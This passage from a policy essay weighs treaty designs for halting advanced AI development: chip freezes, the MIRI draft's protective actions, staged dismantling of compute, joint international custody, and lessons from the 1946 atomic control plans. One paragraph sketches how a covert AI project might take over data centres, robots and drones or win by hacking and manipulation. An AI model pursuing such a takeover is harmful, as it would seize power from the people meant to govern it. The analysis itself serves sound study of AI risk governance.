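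The dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards but may still be too slow. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a million H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about 40 minutes and reach 10^26 in about three days. Challenge inspections and formal findings of a violation also need consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

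The draft therefore relies on "protective actions". Any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage its projects, seize its clusters or destroy them by force. Members should try sanctions and diplomacy first if there is time. Other members agree not to treat a measured action as aggression. This resembles the threat of sabotage under MAIM, except that the target has promised in advance not to retaliate.

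Such a rule could make seizure more likely in a crisis. A government that wanted its rival's chips could claim evidence of an imminent violation and seize them in the name of the agreement. The draft bans permanent occupation and forbids using protective action as a pretext for extracting resources. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could block a finding against it. The article also has no specific rule for captured chips. Negotiators could make seizure much less tempting by requiring the captor to destroy the chips under inspection.

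The research ban partly compensates for these weaknesses. A state that reclaimed its chips after ten years would have old algorithms and few researchers with recent experience, and might need far more than three days' worth of computation. Under Plan A, by contrast, a violator could immediately use a stock of published but forbidden methods. But the ban is hard to verify, and a state that had secretly continued its research could move much faster than its rivals expected.

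### Storage or dismantling

Destroying the chips would give other states more time to respond. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence if governments had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disagrees in *Systematically dismantle the compute supply chain* (2026) and proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

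How much time dismantling buys depends on how far up the supply chain it goes:

| What the state has given up | Rough time to restore its stock |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but its chips are switched off in their racks | Days |
| 90 percent of its chips, with factories still running and output growing as in 2025 | 7 months |
| Its chips and the factories that make them | Several years |
| Chips, factories, lithography machines and the equipment to build those machines | 10 to 20 years |

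Factories matter more than chips here. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, found that adding manufacturing capacity takes years even though demand far exceeds supply. The figure of 10 to 20 years, which includes the time to train advanced AI again, comes from a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, who would also disperse the teams that know how to build the machines. A government in a hurry, with old blueprints and retired engineers, might take less time.

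The owner of switched-off chips could make them harder to reclaim without destroying them. Under inspection, it could remove the switches and cables that link the chips and store those parts in another country, much as the French squadron at Alexandria removed essential parts of its guns. The state would then need replacements before it could train a large model. Getting them might take weeks or months, depending on how many spares it had hidden.

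### Who disarms first?

Neither state would want to destroy its chips while its rival still had a full stock, but taking turns destroying small batches would reduce the risk of going first. Suppose each state has 100 units. If one destroys all of its chips and the other then refuses to destroy any, the balance is 0 to 100. If they take turns destroying 10 units each, the worst balance the first state faces before it learns whether the other will follow is 90 to 100. With batches of one unit, it is 99 to 100.

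The two sides could also destroy matching batches of chips at the same time, with each side's inspectors at the other's site, and start the next batch only after both teams had confirmed that the last was destroyed. Workers should disable the chips before moving them, because a warehouse full of working chips awaiting destruction would be an easy target. The MIRI draft has a useful rule that counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, and bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission.

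Matching batches are harder to agree on when the stocks are unequal. Using the 2025 shares of the world's compute, 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, three possible rules give very different results:

- If both destroy the same number of chips, China has none left when the United States still has 61 points.
- If both destroy the same percentage, the American lead stays at about 5 to 1.
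- If both reduce to the same level, the United States must destroy 61 points before China destroys any.

China would reject the first rule and American leaders would probably reject the third. The second would preserve the present balance, which China may not want to make permanent.

Unequal cuts have worked before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side's inspectors watched the other. Both ended with none of the missiles the treaty covered. But each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had hidden a few missiles. A state that had destroyed all its AI chips would have no other compute to fall back on.

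Hidden chips become more important as declared stocks fall. Suppose two states start with 100 units each and one hides 1.5 units as well:

| Declared stock on each side | Cheater's total compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.015 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0 | Only the cheater has chips |

The states might therefore stop reducing their chips before reaching zero. To limit a cheater's advantage to 20 percent, each would need to keep at least five times as many chips as the other could be hiding, or 7.5 units in this example. Those chips would still be worth seizing, but a state that seized them would have far fewer to use than it would today.

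A member of the AI Futures Project raised the same problem in the group's discussion. A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little strategically under Plan A, but it might matter a great deal if the world's other chips had been dismantled. In the member's scenario, talks about restarting AI are still going on in 2040. By then the covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The member still thought dismantling the chips was plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

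The participant who proposed dismantling puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70 percent, and expects most of the hidden chips to fail after about five years of use, with no factories to make replacements. Even a project that succeeded would then have to build robots and weapons, which other countries would probably see and bomb. Under Plan A, it could instead try to take over data centres, robots and drones that already existed. This is a strong argument for dismantling if military power still depends on factories, but a weaker one if an AI could win by hacking or manipulation. The chips might also last longer if the project kept some switched off as spares.

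Another participant doubted that fear of AI would make governments keep to an agreed limit. If leaders feared AI more, they would agree on a stricter limit, but each would still gain by slightly exceeding it. The proposer answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when they could gain by breaking them. Small, inspected steps would depend less on countries doing so.

### An international owner

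Instead of destroying chips, governments could hand them to an organisation that no single country controls. A proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres and merging them over time. Its staff would use the chips to develop safe AI and defences against AI misuse. Member states would run approved AI systems on the organisation's hardware and gradually regain control of more compute as trust grew.

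Under joint custody, a minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off chips remotely. In a body of 20 countries, six would be enough. The threshold is low so that a few states cannot cheat together and protect one another, but it would also let six countries with an unrelated grievance stop everyone else's AI. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site on its own. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

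The model for the organisation's early structure is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded by treaty in 1951. Its High Authority could make binding decisions about industries that had supplied both sides in two world wars. But the owners kept their mines and steelworks, and a government could have taken back control of those on its soil. The members were also on the same side of the Cold War. The Community is a better precedent for making quick joint decisions than for holding assets that rivals might seize.

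Joint legal ownership would not stop a host country from sending soldiers into a site. If the organisation put all its chips in one country, that country could capture nearly all of the world's frontier compute in a day. Remote switches would help only if the host could not bypass them.

Members would also find it hard to agree on how to divide the compute. The proposal favours quotas that reflect population and need. A quota based on population alone would cut the American share from about 75 percent to about 4 percent, and raise China's from 14 percent to about 17. The United States would give up far more than any other member.

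### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

American officials faced a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked a group of advisers to work out how to control it. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. The group finished its report that March.

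The advisers concluded that inspections alone would fail if countries kept their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. The same plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safer work under licence.

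This would make violations easier to recognise. If a government built its own enrichment plant, it would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for. The same would be true of a large AI cluster outside the joint organisation. Inspectors would only have to find the cluster, not decide whether the program it was running was dangerous.

The report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries because a government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. A seizure would be a clear warning, and the other countries would have comparable plants within their own borders, so the state that broke the agreement would gain a head start but not a monopoly.

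Spreading chips across countries would also limit the gain from seizure. Suppose the organisation has 100 units of compute. If all of it is in one country, the host can seize it all and leave the others with none. If five countries host 20 units each, a host that seizes its share has 20 units against the others' 80. If it also captures a neighbour's site, it has 40 against 60.

The other four countries could respond by pooling their 80 units. Under Plan A's scaling rule, four times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about 2.6 times faster. If the violator needed 30 days, the others would need about 11, so they could wait 18 days before starting and still finish first. If the violator needed only three days, they would have to start within two. They would also be running the race the agreement was meant to prevent, perhaps with rivals such as the United States and China sharing one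 project.

Having enrichment plants of similar size in different countries would have given better protection in 1946 than having AI clusters of similar size would now. A country that seized an enrichment plant would still have needed time to make bombs, and another country that finished its own bombs slightly later could still have deterred an attack. With AI, finishing slightly later might be too late. But chips, unlike enrichment plants, could be locked from abroad. If they required regular authorisation from several members, 20 units seized by a host might stop working within hours.

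### What the Baruch Plan changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but added a promise of swift and certain punishment for violators, whereas Lilienthal's group had relied more on early warning and a balance of plants among countries. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that no country should be able to veto such punishment. Acheson thought the threat would almost certainly destroy any chance of Soviet agreement, because the Soviet Union relied on its veto in a Security Council where it was outnumbered.

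The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or control should come first. Under the American proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. American leaders feared giving up their bombs before inspections had begun. Soviet leaders feared opening their country to inspectors, and ending their own bomb project, while the United States still had a monopoly.

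The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks stalled. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject, but the original might well have failed too. The original also left the United States with its bombs during the transition, and Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. The United States and China are less unequal, since both already have AI chips and could give up some at the same time. They would still have to agree on how many each should surrender and whether either could veto a penalty. The MIRI draft keeps a veto for both countries, which makes it easier to accept than Baruch's plan but lets each block action against itself.

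The table compares the proposals if the United States and China both took part.

| Proposal | Gain from seizure | Breakout time | Equality of losses | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze hardware and improve software | Same share of the world's chips as without a freeze, but less decisive | Long at first, then shorter as software improves | Both lose future growth; the United States keeps its lead in chips | Governments can add chips later but cannot recall algorithms |
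| MIRI halt, with chips monitored in place | Large for a host that reclaims running chips | Days if it already has the methods it needs; longer if the research ban has worked | The United States gives up a larger AI industry | Easy for a state that expels inspectors |
| Verified dismantling | Small, unless somebody has hidden chips | Several years, or 10 to 20 if the equipment makers go too | The United States destroys far more chips unless both destroy the same number | Very hard |
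| Joint custody at one site | Nearly everything for the host, unless remote locks hold | Days | The United States gives up control of the most chips | Easy for the host, hard for everyone else |
| Joint custody spread among countries | Limited to the host's share and any sites it can capture | Days to weeks, but others have comparable chips | The United States gives up control of the most chips | Each host can retake its own share |
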